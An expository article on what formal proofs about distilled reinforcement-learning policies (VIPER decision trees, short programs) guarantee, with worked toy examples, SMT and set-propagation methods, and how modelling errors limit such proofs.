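# What a verified distilled policy guarantees and what it says nothing about

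## What is a distilled policy, and what form does a proof about it take?

A distilled policy is a small decision tree or short program trained to imitate a neural network that controls a system, such as a cart that balances a pole or a quadrotor in flight. Researchers make the copy because it is easier to verify. Proving that a network will never steer a quadrotor out of its corridor can take hours of computing and may fail, while proving it for a tree that does the same job may take a few minutes. The usual algorithm for making such a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

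The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each moment the system is in some state, a list of numbers such as the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, such as a push to the left. The dynamics model is the set of equations or transition probabilities that determine the next state from the current state and action. The policy and the system form a closed loop because each action affects the next state, which determines the next action. The network that the tree imitates is called the teacher network or, in some papers, the oracle.

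The smallest useful example has a single number as its state. Let x be a position on a line, and let the next position be

x′ = 1.1x + 0.2u,

where the action u is either −1 or +1. Left alone, the position drifts away from zero by a tenth of its value at every step; the controller can push it by 0.2 in either direction. The system starts somewhere in the start set [−0.5, 0.5] and should never leave the safe set [−1, 1]. With no push at all, a start at 0.5 would cross the boundary on the eighth step. The distilled policy is a tree with one test and two leaves: if x is at least 0 it outputs −1, otherwise +1. A simulation from 0.5 runs through 0.35, 0.185, 0.0035 and −0.196, and then hops about near zero. That is reassuring, but the start set contains infinitely many other points, and a simulation covers one of them at a time.

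*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two layers of difficulty in proving things about the network itself. Even for a single decision, checking whether any input in a small region leads to a bad action is NP-hard for networks with the common piecewise-linear units, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network. The closed loop is harder still, because the policy steers the system into the states it must handle next, and small errors add up. A policy that reacts sensibly near every single state can still drive the system out of the safe set after many steps. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared networks with decision trees on the single-decision question. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states of the video game Pong and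 ran for an hour on a fifth without an answer. The same kind of question about a decision tree took under three seconds per state. Network verifiers have improved since then, but they can still take exponential time in the worst case.

### How VIPER makes the copy

VIPER needs the teacher network, a system to run it in, and an estimate of the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the future reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the future reward from following the teacher from state s onward. The algorithm then repeats the following round.

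1. Run the current tree for a number of episodes and record the states that it passes through. In the opening round there is no tree yet, so the teacher takes its place.
2. Label every recorded state with the action that the teacher would take there.
3. Add these pairs of state and action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample from the whole pile, with each state's chance proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the reward that the worst available action would throw away.
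5. Fit a new decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one threshold at a time.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that scores best in cross-validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same loop to teams of agents, with one tree per agent.

The first three steps come from an older imitation method, DAGGER (short for "dataset aggregation"), and they fix a weakness of plain copying. A tree trained only on the teacher's own runs would have no examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it would make more mistakes there.

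VIPER introduced the weighting in step 4. Suppose that in the running example the reward is 1 for every step inside the safe set. At x = 0.01 the two actions lead to −0.189 and 0.211, and the teacher can recover from either, so the state's weight is zero or close to it. At x = 0.95 one action leads back to 0.845, but the other leads to 1.245, outside the safe set, and loses all later reward. If a run reached x = 0.95, that state would be much more likely to be sampled than x = 0.01. Some teachers have no Q-function because their training adjusted the action probabilities directly. For these, VIPER replaces the Q-value with the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each action.

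The training target is therefore reward, and agreement with the teacher matters only as far as it earns reward. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor where the policy starts in the middle. One place short of the left end, a side door leads down to a prize worth T, the number of steps allowed. At the right end is a prize worth slightly less, T − α. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door, so it walks past and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher nearly everywhere but collects T − α. With 30 steps and α = 0.5, the copies score 0 and 29.5, against the teacher's 30, but a count of disagreements would rank the copy that scores 0 first.

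The example reflects an exact identity. The expected reward by which the copy falls short of the teacher equals the expected sum, over the copy's own runs, of the value each of its actions loses according to the teacher's Q-function. Disagreeing with the teacher in states where every action is equally good loses no reward, so VIPER doesn't need branches to match it there. This is a large part of why its trees stay small. At a perfect score on Atari Pong, VIPER's tree had 769 nodes, while the tree from DAGGER, with plain agreement as its target, had 7,967. However, a VIPER tree's score doesn't show how often it chooses the same action as its teacher. That share, called fidelity, has to be measured separately.

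VIPER seeks reward by imitating a teacher, not by maximising reward directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared it with an optimiser that searches for the best tree of a given size, and found that imitation does significantly worse under a tight size limit, because the tree uses some of its few branches on states it never reaches. The VIPER paper's guarantee that one of the policies it produces comes close to the teacher's reward requires a convex training loss. Decision trees do not have one, so for them the method is a heuristic.

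None of the five steps includes a safety check. Danger affects training only through lost reward, and only in states that some run visited. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) points out that imitation does not guarantee correctness, so the finished tree needs a separate analysis.

### Two ways to verify a tree

The analysis is feasible because of the tree's shape. Each test compares one number in the state with a threshold, so every leaf corresponds to a box of states, and inside that box the action never changes. Put the tree into the closed loop and the loop splits into a list of cases, one for each leaf. In the running example there are two:

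- if x ≥ 0, then x′ = 1.1x − 0.2;
- if x < 0, then x′ = 1.1x + 0.2.

One way to verify the tree is to turn this list into a formula for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For a proof over ten steps, the formula uses variables x₀ to x₁₀ for the successive positions and has three conditions: x₀ lies between −0.5 and 0.5; each position follows from the one before by the two cases above; and at some step the position is below −1 or above 1. The last condition is the negation of the property to be proved. If the solver finds numbers that satisfy all three, they describe a failing run. If it establishes that no such numbers exist, the property holds for all starting points. Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 in this way, including on a 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong.

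The formula grows with every step it covers, and the encoding works best when each case is linear, as here. The equations for a cart with a pole are not linear, so Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation before calling the solver, and the solver's result applies to that approximation.

The other way, set propagation, tracks a set of states instead of single runs. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a substantial part of recent work on learned policies uses it because it scales well. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear version for trees. The method starts with the set of states the system may be in now and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in one leaf's box and has one action. It then moves each piece through the dynamics with that action, gathers the results, checks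 whether any of them extends outside the safe set, and repeats the process.

In the running example, the start set [−0.5, 0.5] splits at 0 into two halves. The right half, [0, 0.5], gets the action −1 and lands in [−0.2, 0.35]. The left half is its mirror image and lands in [−0.35, 0.2]. So after one step, every run is in [−0.35, 0.35]. The same calculation gives [−0.2, 0.2] after the second step and again after the third.

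With one state variable, this arithmetic is exact, because a linear rule maps an interval to an interval. With several, the dynamics usually tilt or bend a box, and the verifier has to enclose the result in a new upright box, which also contains some states that no run can reach. The computed set may therefore be too large but never too small. This makes the method sound, meaning that a "safe" verdict is a proof, provided the stated assumptions hold. An "unsafe" verdict is weaker, because the state outside the safe region may be one that no run can reach.

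König and colleagues measured how often this happens on two standard control tasks. On cart-pole the median excess in a single step was at most 0.02 per cent of the box's width, but the excess accumulates, because a box that only just overlaps a neighbouring leaf yields an extra piece with a different action. They also cut the part of the start set that led to a first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step where that violation had occurred. On mountain-car, where a car has to rock itself out of a valley, false alarms were rare, since 98.6 per cent of the start regions without a proof contained a real run that failed. As an alternative to boxes they offer zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that follow a tilt exactly. Zonotopes lose precision at the threshold cuts instead, because a cut zonotope is generally no longer a zonotope.

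### Safety without a time limit

A formula over ten steps, or ten rounds of propagation, gives a proof for only ten steps. Removing the limit requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the start set and that the closed loop never leaves. If the invariant lies within the safe set, the system is safe forever, because every run starts inside the invariant and each step keeps it there.

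For the running example, the start set [−0.5, 0.5] is itself an inductive invariant. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the tree outputs −1 and the next position lies in [−0.2, 0.35]. By symmetry, if x is negative, the next position lies in [−0.35, 0.2]. Both intervals are inside [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside [−1, 1], so the tree keeps the system safe forever from every point of the start set. A solver can confirm this by checking a single step instead of a long chain of steps. It searches for a position in [−0.5, 0.5] whose successor lies outside that interval, and finds none.

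A set can lie well inside the safe set and still not work for the proof. For example, a proof attempt with the interval [−0.1, 0.1] fails even though the system is safe, because from x = 0 the tree's push lands at −0.2, outside the interval. Finding a set that works is often the hard part. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm finds one through propagation. It checks whether the newly computed sets lie within those it has already covered, and if they all do, no later step can reach anything new. In the example, this happens after the first step, because [−0.35, 0.35] lies within [−0.5, 0.5]. With this check they proved that a five-node tree balances the pole on a cart indefinitely.

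But verifying trees also has hard limits. The same paper proves that the question is PSPACE-complete for a bounded number of steps and undecidable without a bound, even for systems in which the action is just added to the state. (PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and no algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem.) In practice, verification is difficult because a tree with ℓ leaves can cut each set into up to ℓ pieces at every step, so k steps can produce up to ℓ^k pieces. König and colleagues discard any piece that lies inside another with the same action, but their verifier still ran out of memory on most of the cart-pole trees they tried to improve.

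Two studies indicate how much easier a tree is to verify than a network. Schilling and colleagues distilled a tree of 177 nodes from a network that flies a quadrotor. To verify the network, an earlier team had to split the start set into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Verifying the tree for the whole start set took 6.5 minutes, or 84 seconds according to another figure in the same paper. This comparison is rough because the tools differ. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner one, because it converts networks into trees that compute exactly the same function. Verification was up to 21 times faster on the tree for mountain-car and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. That speed-up came from the tree form alone, whereas a distilled tree is usually also a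 simpler function than the network.

### The general form of the theorem

Whichever method produces it, the result has the same shape. For a property of the "stay safe" kind, König and colleagues write it like this, with π for the tree and f for the dynamics model:

for every start state s₀ in S₀ and every step t ≤ n, the state sₜ lies in the safe set, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

A proof about a distilled policy establishes that a specific property holds for a specific tree, dynamics model, state description, start set and horizon. The property and all five of these must be specified before anything can be proved.

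| Slot | Running example | Cart-pole in König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One test, two leaves | A decision tree of depth 7 |
| Dynamics model | x′ = 1.1x + 0.2u | The equations of the standard CartPole simulator |
| State description | The exact position | The exact position and speed of the cart, angle and angular speed of the pole |
| Start set | [−0.5, 0.5] | All four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05 |
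| Horizon | Unlimited | 200 steps |
| Property | x stays in [−1, 1] | Cart within 2.4 of the centre, pole within 0.2094 radians of upright |

The right-hand column shows what König and colleagues set out to prove. Because of the memory limit, they reached a mean of at least 92.7 steps, so the theorems they proved cover a shorter horizon than the one in that column.

The policy in the formula is the tree, with its particular thresholds and leaves, so anyone who retrains the tree needs a new proof. The teacher network does not appear in the formula.

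The dynamics function f must be known in advance, which König and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. The form of f also determines which times the theorem covers. If f gives the state only at each control step, the theorem covers only the moments at which the controller acts. Schilling and colleagues draw a quadrotor path that is inside its corridor at each of those moments but briefly outside it in between. Their method covers the intervals as well.

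The state description is the list of quantities used to write the tree and the proof. It is easy to overlook when it is the same as the real state, as in the running example. The two differ in Atari Pong, where the teacher network takes images of the screen as input, while the tree takes a short list of positions and speeds that other software extracts from those images.

Proofs about the same task can cover very different start sets. On mountain-car, König and colleagues covered every start position the task defines, while related proofs had covered between 15 and 30 per cent of them.

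The property can also be a goal rather than a "stay safe" condition. On mountain-car, the property is that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every start position. Other properties concern a single decision. Bastani and colleagues had no dynamics model for Atari Pong, so they could not prove anything about whole games. Instead, they computed how far each of five chosen states could shift before the tree's action changed. Such a theorem includes no dynamics or horizon, so it does not cover where the ball goes next.

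## What does a successful proof establish?

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler game whose rules they knew completely and proved a property of whole games played in it. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom edge of the screen. The ball rebounds from the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

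### Proving that a tree never loses

The state consists of five numbers: the ball's horizontal position x and height y, its horizontal and vertical velocities, and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the ball moves at most 2 units per step in either direction, and the paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre. The player loses when y is 0 and the ball is 4 or more units from the paddle's centre. At every step the tree outputs left, right or stay.

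The rules are piecewise linear, meaning that the states fall into finitely many regions and a linear formula gives the next state within each region. In open space, the next position is the old position plus the velocity. At a side wall, the horizontal velocity changes sign. The tree's leaves divide the regions further, because the paddle's movement depends on the leaf. The result is a longer list of cases like the two in the running example.

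Bastani and colleagues also assume that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1. Without a lower bound, the ball could sink so slowly that no fixed number of steps would guarantee its return. A rebound only flips the sign of the ball's vertical velocity, so its vertical speed stays at least 1. The longest trip, from the top of the screen to the bottom and back, is 40 units, so it takes at most 40 steps.

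The property to prove is therefore that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be there again within the next 40 steps. In the running example, the position never leaves the invariant interval, but here the ball may leave the upper half as long as it always comes back. Missing the ball ends the game, so each return means that the paddle has not missed. Each return starts a new period of 40 steps to which the same result applies, so a proof about 40 steps covers games of any length.

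The formula for the solver Z3 has variables for 41 successive states, 205 numbers in all. It requires that the ball starts in the upper half at an allowed speed, that each state follows from the one before by the rule for its region, and that the ball is never in the upper half again. To simplify the search, Bastani and colleagues considered only starts with a falling ball and checked only that the ball is rising by the end, since a rising ball in the game always reaches the upper half.

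The neural network averaged 250 steps, the maximum score, over 50 games. VIPER distilled it into a tree of 31 nodes, which also had a perfect score, but Z3 found a run in which the tree loses. The ball starts close to the screen's edge, and the paddle swings back and forth and can fail to meet it. The network didn't fail this way. The losing run is real because the formula encodes the game's exact rules, whereas set propagation, which approximates the rules with boxes, can raise false alarms.

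Bastani and colleagues then studied the losing run by hand and found a group of states in which the tree's action was clearly bad. They added a test at the top of the tree that gives those states a safer action. Separately, they kept the original tree and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 found no losing run with either change, and every check took just under five seconds.

Lengthening the paddle changes the game. The rule for rebounds and the definition of a loss both depend on the paddle's length, so the new theorem has a different dynamics model and a different property. The tree is the same one that failed, and it still loses in the game for which VIPER distilled it.

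The same manoeuvre is possible in the running example. Suppose distillation had put the tree's threshold at 0.8 instead of 0, so that the tree pushes right everywhere below 0.8. From 0.5 the position moves to 0.75 and then to 1.025, outside the safe set. Moving the threshold back to 0 repairs the policy. But halving the push from 0.2 to 0.1 also leads to a proof, even with the threshold at 0.8, because every position in [−1, 1] is then followed by another position in [−1, 1], which makes the interval an inductive invariant. An engineer may reasonably decide to fit a weaker motor, but until someone does, the theorem doesn't apply to the actual machine.

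### What 50 perfect games leave open

For the tree with the extra node, Bastani and colleagues state in their theorem that the player never loses, however long the game lasts, provided that the game follows the model's rules exactly and starts with the ball in the upper half, with a vertical speed between 1 and 2 and a horizontal speed of at most 2. The ball's starting horizontal position and the paddle's starting position can be anything.

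Testing cannot give the guarantee that a proof gives. A tree that lost one game in 17 would still get through 50 randomly chosen games unbeaten about 5 per cent of the time, so 50 unbeaten games are only moderate evidence against a loss rate that high. More games would lower that probability, but never to zero. The estimated loss rate would also apply only to games of up to 250 steps, with starts drawn in the same way as in the test games.

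Failures can be far rarer than one in 17. König and colleagues used VIPER to train a cart-pole decision tree that had a near-perfect average score but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a start state that leads to failure.

The losing run is also useful because an engineer can inspect its actual positions and speeds. König and colleagues have automated the step from failure to repair. For every set of states that violates the property, their verifier records the actions that led there, then runs the dynamics model backwards along those actions to an earlier region from which the violation followed. Half of the new training episodes start in such regions, and the verifier then checks the retrained tree.

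They tried this on mountain-car with 12 trees that had learned directly from reward, not from a teacher. At first, the verifier could prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from an average of 55.7 per cent of the start regions. After at most five rounds of retraining and checking, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every start region. With ordinary start states in place of counterexamples, 46 of 60 did. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining and checking again, and the counterexamples added a smaller amount.

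### Proofs about programs

Short programs, like trees, translate well into logic. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that imitate a neural network driving a car in the racing simulator TORCS. One program controls acceleration and reads only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and distance from the centre line. Its target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The command is a weighted sum of the current gap between engine speed and the target, the sum of the last five gaps, and the latest change in engine speed.

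Verma and colleagues proved a smoothness property of this program. If the recent readings of engine speed change by less than 0.006 in total, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. A reader can check this bound by hand. The change in engine speed has a weight of 48.79, so it contributes at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. Crossing the centre-line threshold shifts the target by 0.04, which at a weight of 3.97 adds about 0.16. The other effects add less than 0.03, for a total of about 0.48.

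They also proved that the acceleration command lies between −54.53 and 53.03 whenever the sensor readings are within their normal ranges. They call these bounds "not very useful" in TORCS, because the simulator clips the commands to a fixed range anyway.

Neither theorem contains a dynamics model, a set of starting states or a time horizon. Both hold for all sensor readings that meet the stated conditions, on any track and with any car, even if the simulator's physics is wrong. But without a dynamics model they don't rule out a crash, because a car can leave the road even when its acceleration is smooth.

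In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) proved a property of the closed loop. Their policy consists of several small trees, called experts, and a linear rule that chooses which expert handles the current state. Ordinary trees can only split the state space parallel to its axes, and the linear rule compensates for this. In a grid world where the right action changes along a diagonal, VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while their policy needed 3 nodes on both.

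During training, the model selects an expert with a softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Solvers such as Z3 handle exponentials poorly. Vasic and colleagues avoid them by always using the most probable expert. That expert also has the highest linear score, so comparing linear scores can replace the softmax without any approximation. This replacement doesn't work for the version of their model that averages the experts' votes, and the proofs don't apply to that version.

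All the policies checked passed a cart-pole test limited, as in Bastani and colleagues' work, to ten steps and linear equations. The check took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds for policies with two experts and up to 336 seconds for those with eight. One of the cart-pole policies is short enough to print as a single rule: go right if 2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart speed + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × the pole's angular speed is greater than −1, and otherwise go left.

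More recently, language models have written control programs without a teacher network to imitate. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for hot steel rolling, where a slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. A simulator scored every attempt, and the model used the scores to revise its code. An automated audit then combined Z3 proofs with static analysis and randomised tests, and proved key safety properties for all 174 controllers. The median audit took 0.05 seconds.

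The audited properties cover the commands a controller issues, not the resulting force and torque. In 81 simulated test cases, the best controller exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written one. This does not contradict the proofs, which did not cover those limits.

Sometimes a neural network can be verified directly, without going through a program. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks and then verified those networks. This works because the environments are finite. A tool called COOL-MC starts in the initial state, runs the network in every state it can reach, and builds the complete closed loop of network and environment. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the loop satisfies a requirement, for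 example that a robot reaches its goal without a collision. In all 18 runs on three such environments, the first network the language model wrote achieved the best possible probability.

Another of Gross's experiments used a harder requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4 per cent, but the network no longer met the requirement, which only a fresh check after the edit revealed. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

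Not every readable program comes with a proof. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turn distilled trees into Python code that experts can read and correct, but this is inspection, not verification. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on programs that schedule jobs in a workshop, claims that such programs can offer formal guarantees, but illustrates this with a plot of 20,000 sampled state-action pairs, which is a test rather than a proof.

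### What the reader still has to trust

If Z3 finds a losing run, anyone can check it by replaying it in the game, without trusting Z3. If it finds none, it returns only "unsatisfiable", and accepting that answer means trusting that a large, complicated program is correct. The invariant [−0.5, 0.5] in the running example requires less trust, because anyone can check it with two lines of arithmetic.

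A solver can be more useful if it helps produce evidence that a simpler program can recheck. *LLM2Cert* (2026) applies this idea to certificates written by language models, checking them with SMT solvers and with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

The encoding, which translates the game and tree into a formula, needs at least as much care. In the paper by Bastani and colleagues, the printed formula for a single step of the game joins the cases with "or", so that being in region 1 implies rule 1, or being in region 2 implies rule 2, and so on. An implication is true whenever its condition is false. Since a state lies in only one region, the implications for all the other regions are true, so the whole formula is true whatever the next state is and, taken literally, lets the ball jump anywhere.

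The intended word must have been "and". With "or", Z3 would have found a losing run for every tree, including the repaired one, because a ball that can jump anywhere need never return to the upper half. Z3 found no such run after the repairs, so the code almost certainly used "and". The error in the paper is harmless, but it shows how easily authors and reviewers can miss a mistake in a one-line formula.

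An encoding that leaves out real runs is dangerous because the solver can then prove a false property. Suppose someone encodes the running example with the cases "x ≥ 0" and "x ≤ 0", joined by "and". At x = 0 both rules apply, and they require different next positions, −0.2 and 0.2. No run through 0 satisfies the formula, so the solver leaves out all such runs without warning. If the conditions on the start state contradicted each other, it would leave out every run, and any property would count as proved. A common safeguard is to remove the property from the formula and have the solver look for any run. This check detects the contradictory start conditions but not the missing runs through 0, because other runs still satisfy the formula.

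A theorem's description can also omit something the result depends on. In the Pong game, the theorem as worded covers a start with the ball halfway up at the right-hand wall, falling at 2 units per step, and the paddle at the left-hand wall. The ball lands after five steps. To meet it, the paddle has to travel more than 26 of the 30 units, which is over 5 units per step. The published parameters do not include the paddle's speed. Either the paddle is that fast or the code uses a narrower start set than the text describes, and anyone applying the result needs to know which.

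The formula and the program also differ in rounding. Z3 calculates with exact numbers, while a controller on a real machine rounds each result. König and colleagues checked trees before and after pruning, which removes superfluous nodes without changing any action. The number of steps they could verify still differed slightly, which they attribute to rounding errors near the thresholds. In the running example, rounding could turn a position of exactly 0 into a tiny negative number and so reverse the push, making the next position 0.2 instead of −0.2. Both are well inside the invariant, so the conclusion still holds, but it might not if the proof had no margin.

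Storm's probabilities are likewise exact only up to a small numerical error, which matters when a result is very close to the required threshold. In Gross's set-up, if the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC replaces it with the alphabetically first available action. Storm checks the network together with this rule, so a developer who installs the network without the rule is running a different policy.

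## What is left of the proof if the model of the dynamics is wrong?

When an engineer installs a verified tree on a real cart, the tree, the start set and the property stay the same, and only the dynamics differ from the theorem. In the theorem, the function f determines every next state, but on the real cart the motor, the track and the air do. The theorem covers all runs that f can produce, so it covers the real cart only as long as the cart moves as f predicts.

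If the cart moves differently from the model f, the theorem is still true of f but no longer applies to the cart. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the same limit for software-controlled machines, where a safety proof for a model implies that the machine is safe only to the extent that the model is adequate.

No model is exact, and an ordinary proof doesn't show how wrong f can be before the conclusion fails. In the running example, the proof assumes that the motor's push is 0.2. The tree still keeps the position safe if the push is 0.06, but with a push of 0.04, a run from 0.5 leaves the safe set. The proof doesn't show where between 0.06 and 0.04 safety fails.

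### The models in published proofs

Researchers have proved properties of trees with very different kinds of f.

| System and source | Dynamics in the theorem | What the theorem leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues | The game's own rules | Nothing, since the rules define the game |
| Cart-pole, upright for ten steps, Bastani and colleagues | A linear approximation | The approximation error, and any difference from a real cart |
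| Cart-pole, stability, Bastani and colleagues | A degree-5 Taylor polynomial | The approximation error, and any difference from a real cart |
| Cart-pole, König and colleagues | The simulator's equations, with intervals that enclose all errors of calculation | Any difference from a real cart |
| Cart-pole and quadrotor, Schilling and colleagues | Differential equations, with sets that enclose all errors of calculation | Any difference from the real machine |
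| Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues | None | Whole games |

Researchers introduce an approximation error when they simplify known equations so that a solver can handle them, and they can bound this error with mathematics alone. A modelling error is the difference between the equations and the machine's actual behaviour, so bounding it requires measurements.

The linear cart-pole model replaces the sine of the pole's angle with the angle itself, among other simplifications. At 12 degrees, where König and colleagues count the pole as fallen, the two differ by about 0.7 per cent. Bastani and colleagues correctly point out that the approximation is good as long as the angle stays small, but the formula they gave to Z3 has no term for the remaining difference. For future work, they suggest enclosing the true equations between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.

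König and colleagues already use set propagation to enclose the reachable states in boxes, and their verifier rounds every bound outwards. A "safe" verdict therefore holds for the simulator's equations despite the curved dynamics and the verifier's rounding errors. It does not show that a physical cart obeys those equations.

Stability requires more than staying upright, because the state must return to the target and settle there. Bastani and colleagues found that neither the network nor its tree was stable, since a perfect reward requires only that the pole doesn't fall. They therefore distilled a three-node tree from a classical controller that has a stability guarantee for the linear approximation. For the proof they computed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every run until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a swing with friction. The result covers all starts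 at which every state variable is within 0.03 of the target. The degree-5 polynomial is extremely close to the equations in a region this small, but a modelling error can still invalidate the guarantee. For example, a slight slope in the track would act as a constant push and shift the point at which the system comes to rest.

### What happens between two control steps

Even a perfect f can miss part of the motion if it gives the state only when the controller acts. Suppose a vehicle is at position 0.9 and moves outward at speed 1, the safe limit is at 1, and the controller brakes with a deceleration of 2 until its next decision one time unit later. The position after time t is 0.9 + t − t². The vehicle crosses the limit, reaches 1.15 at t = 0.5, and is back at 0.9 at t = 1. A proof that checks only the control steps would count this run as safe, because the position is 0.9 at both steps.

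The running example doesn't have this problem if its position changes smoothly, at a rate that depends only on the position and the current push. The push is constant between two control steps, so the position moves in a single direction and stays between its values at those steps. The vehicle can overshoot because it has momentum.

A finer time grid makes such a miss less likely but cannot rule it out, and it makes the solver's formula longer. Schilling and colleagues avoid the grid. In their set-up, the tree reads the state at regular intervals and holds its action until the next reading, while the system evolves continuously according to differential equations.

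The algorithm is a version of set propagation. For each set of states with the same action, it solves the differential equations for all starting points at once, using a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. From this model it computes two sets. The first contains every state the system can pass through during the time step, and the algorithm checks it against the unsafe region. The second contains only the states at the end of the time step, which are the tree's next inputs.

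Schilling and colleagues prove that the result encloses every reachable state at every moment, as long as the cutting and solving steps never return too small a set. Most of the imprecision comes from the cuts, because the algorithm must put a box around a curved set before cutting it cleanly.

They verified trees for four systems:

- **Quadrotor.** The tree has eight actions, and they trained it on 500 decisions of a neural network. From any start within 0.05 of the origin in the two horizontal directions, at rest, it flies to the end of the corridor without leaving it. The flight takes 30 control steps of 0.2 time units each.
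- **Cart-pole.** The pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright, about 3.4 degrees (one passage prints degrees, but the equations need radians). The analysis covers 25 control steps.
- **Acrobot.** This is a pair of linked rods that must swing its free end up to a given height. Trees of seven and nine nodes both succeed, but the start set consists of one isolated state and a box 0.001 wide in each angle.
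- **Mountain-car.** The car reaches the top within 132 steps. The model of this system is itself in discrete time.

The cart-pole result extends to unlimited time only for the pole. Schilling and colleagues found that the set of possible angles and angular speeds stops growing, but not the set of cart positions. This is enough to prove that the pole stays up, because neither the pole's equations nor the tree's tests involve the cart's position or speed. However, the theorem would still hold if the cart drifted along the track forever.

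JuliaReach, a general-purpose verifier, analysed the first four control steps of cart-pole in 22 seconds but stalled at the fifth, the first that required it to cut a set. In a preliminary attempt with the specialised algorithm, Schilling and colleagues could not verify a cart-pole system that starts with the pole hanging down.

A continuous-time proof also covers the time between control steps, but it still relies on the same equations. In the quadrotor model, horizontal acceleration is 9.81 times the tangent of the tilt angle, and the tree sets the tilt directly. The model therefore assumes that the quadrotor tilts instantly and flies in still air without drag. None of the four systems is modelled with an error term.

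### How much error the running example survives

Adding an error term to the running example gives

x′ = 1.1x + 0.2u + d, where d lies between −e and e.

The error d can take a different value at every step, and the proof must hold for the worst possible sequence of values. The proof makes no assumption about the cause of the error, which could be wind, friction or a worn motor.

Without an error, the tree moves every position between 0 and 0.5 into [−0.2, 0.35]. With an error of at most e per step, the next position lies in [−0.2 − e, 0.35 + e], which fits inside [−0.5, 0.5] as long as e is at most 0.15. Negative positions give the same limit by symmetry. For any error up to 0.15 per step, [−0.5, 0.5] is therefore still an inductive invariant, so the tree keeps the system safe forever.

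That margin is large enough to cover a true drift factor of 1.4 instead of 1.1, or a motor that loses three-quarters of its push, if nothing else is wrong. But all errors count against the same margin. A drift factor of 1.2 uses up to 0.05 of it and a push of 0.15 uses another 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for all other errors.

Now let the error be a constant outward push of 0.16. From 0.5 the next position is 0.55 − 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.51, then 0.521, and after t steps it is

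0.4 + 0.1 × 1.1ᵗ.

The position is 0.956 at step 18 and leaves the safe set at step 19, when it reaches 1.012. A motor that delivers a fifth of its rated push would produce the same run, because its push of 0.04 is 0.16 less than the rated 0.2.

The formula also explains why the limit is sharp. With a constant outward error e, the tree's push and the drift balance at the position 2 − 10e. Below that point the tree brings the position back, but above it the drift carries the position outward. At e = 0.15 the balance point is 0.5, the edge of the start set. With any larger error, a run from 0.5 starts above the balance point and eventually leaves, so no other invariant could make the proof work. With an error of 0.151, the run leaves at step 42. A proof over a short horizon can therefore succeed even when the modelling error eventually makes the run leave. With an error of 0.16, a ten-step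 proof would still succeed, because the position has reached only 0.66 by then.

Sometimes a smaller start set restores the guarantee. The interval [−0.4, 0.4] is invariant even with an error of 0.16, since a state of 0.4 moves to at most 0.4 and a state of 0 moves to −0.36 at worst. With an error above about 0.164, shrinking the start set no longer works, and even a run from 0 can leave the safe set.

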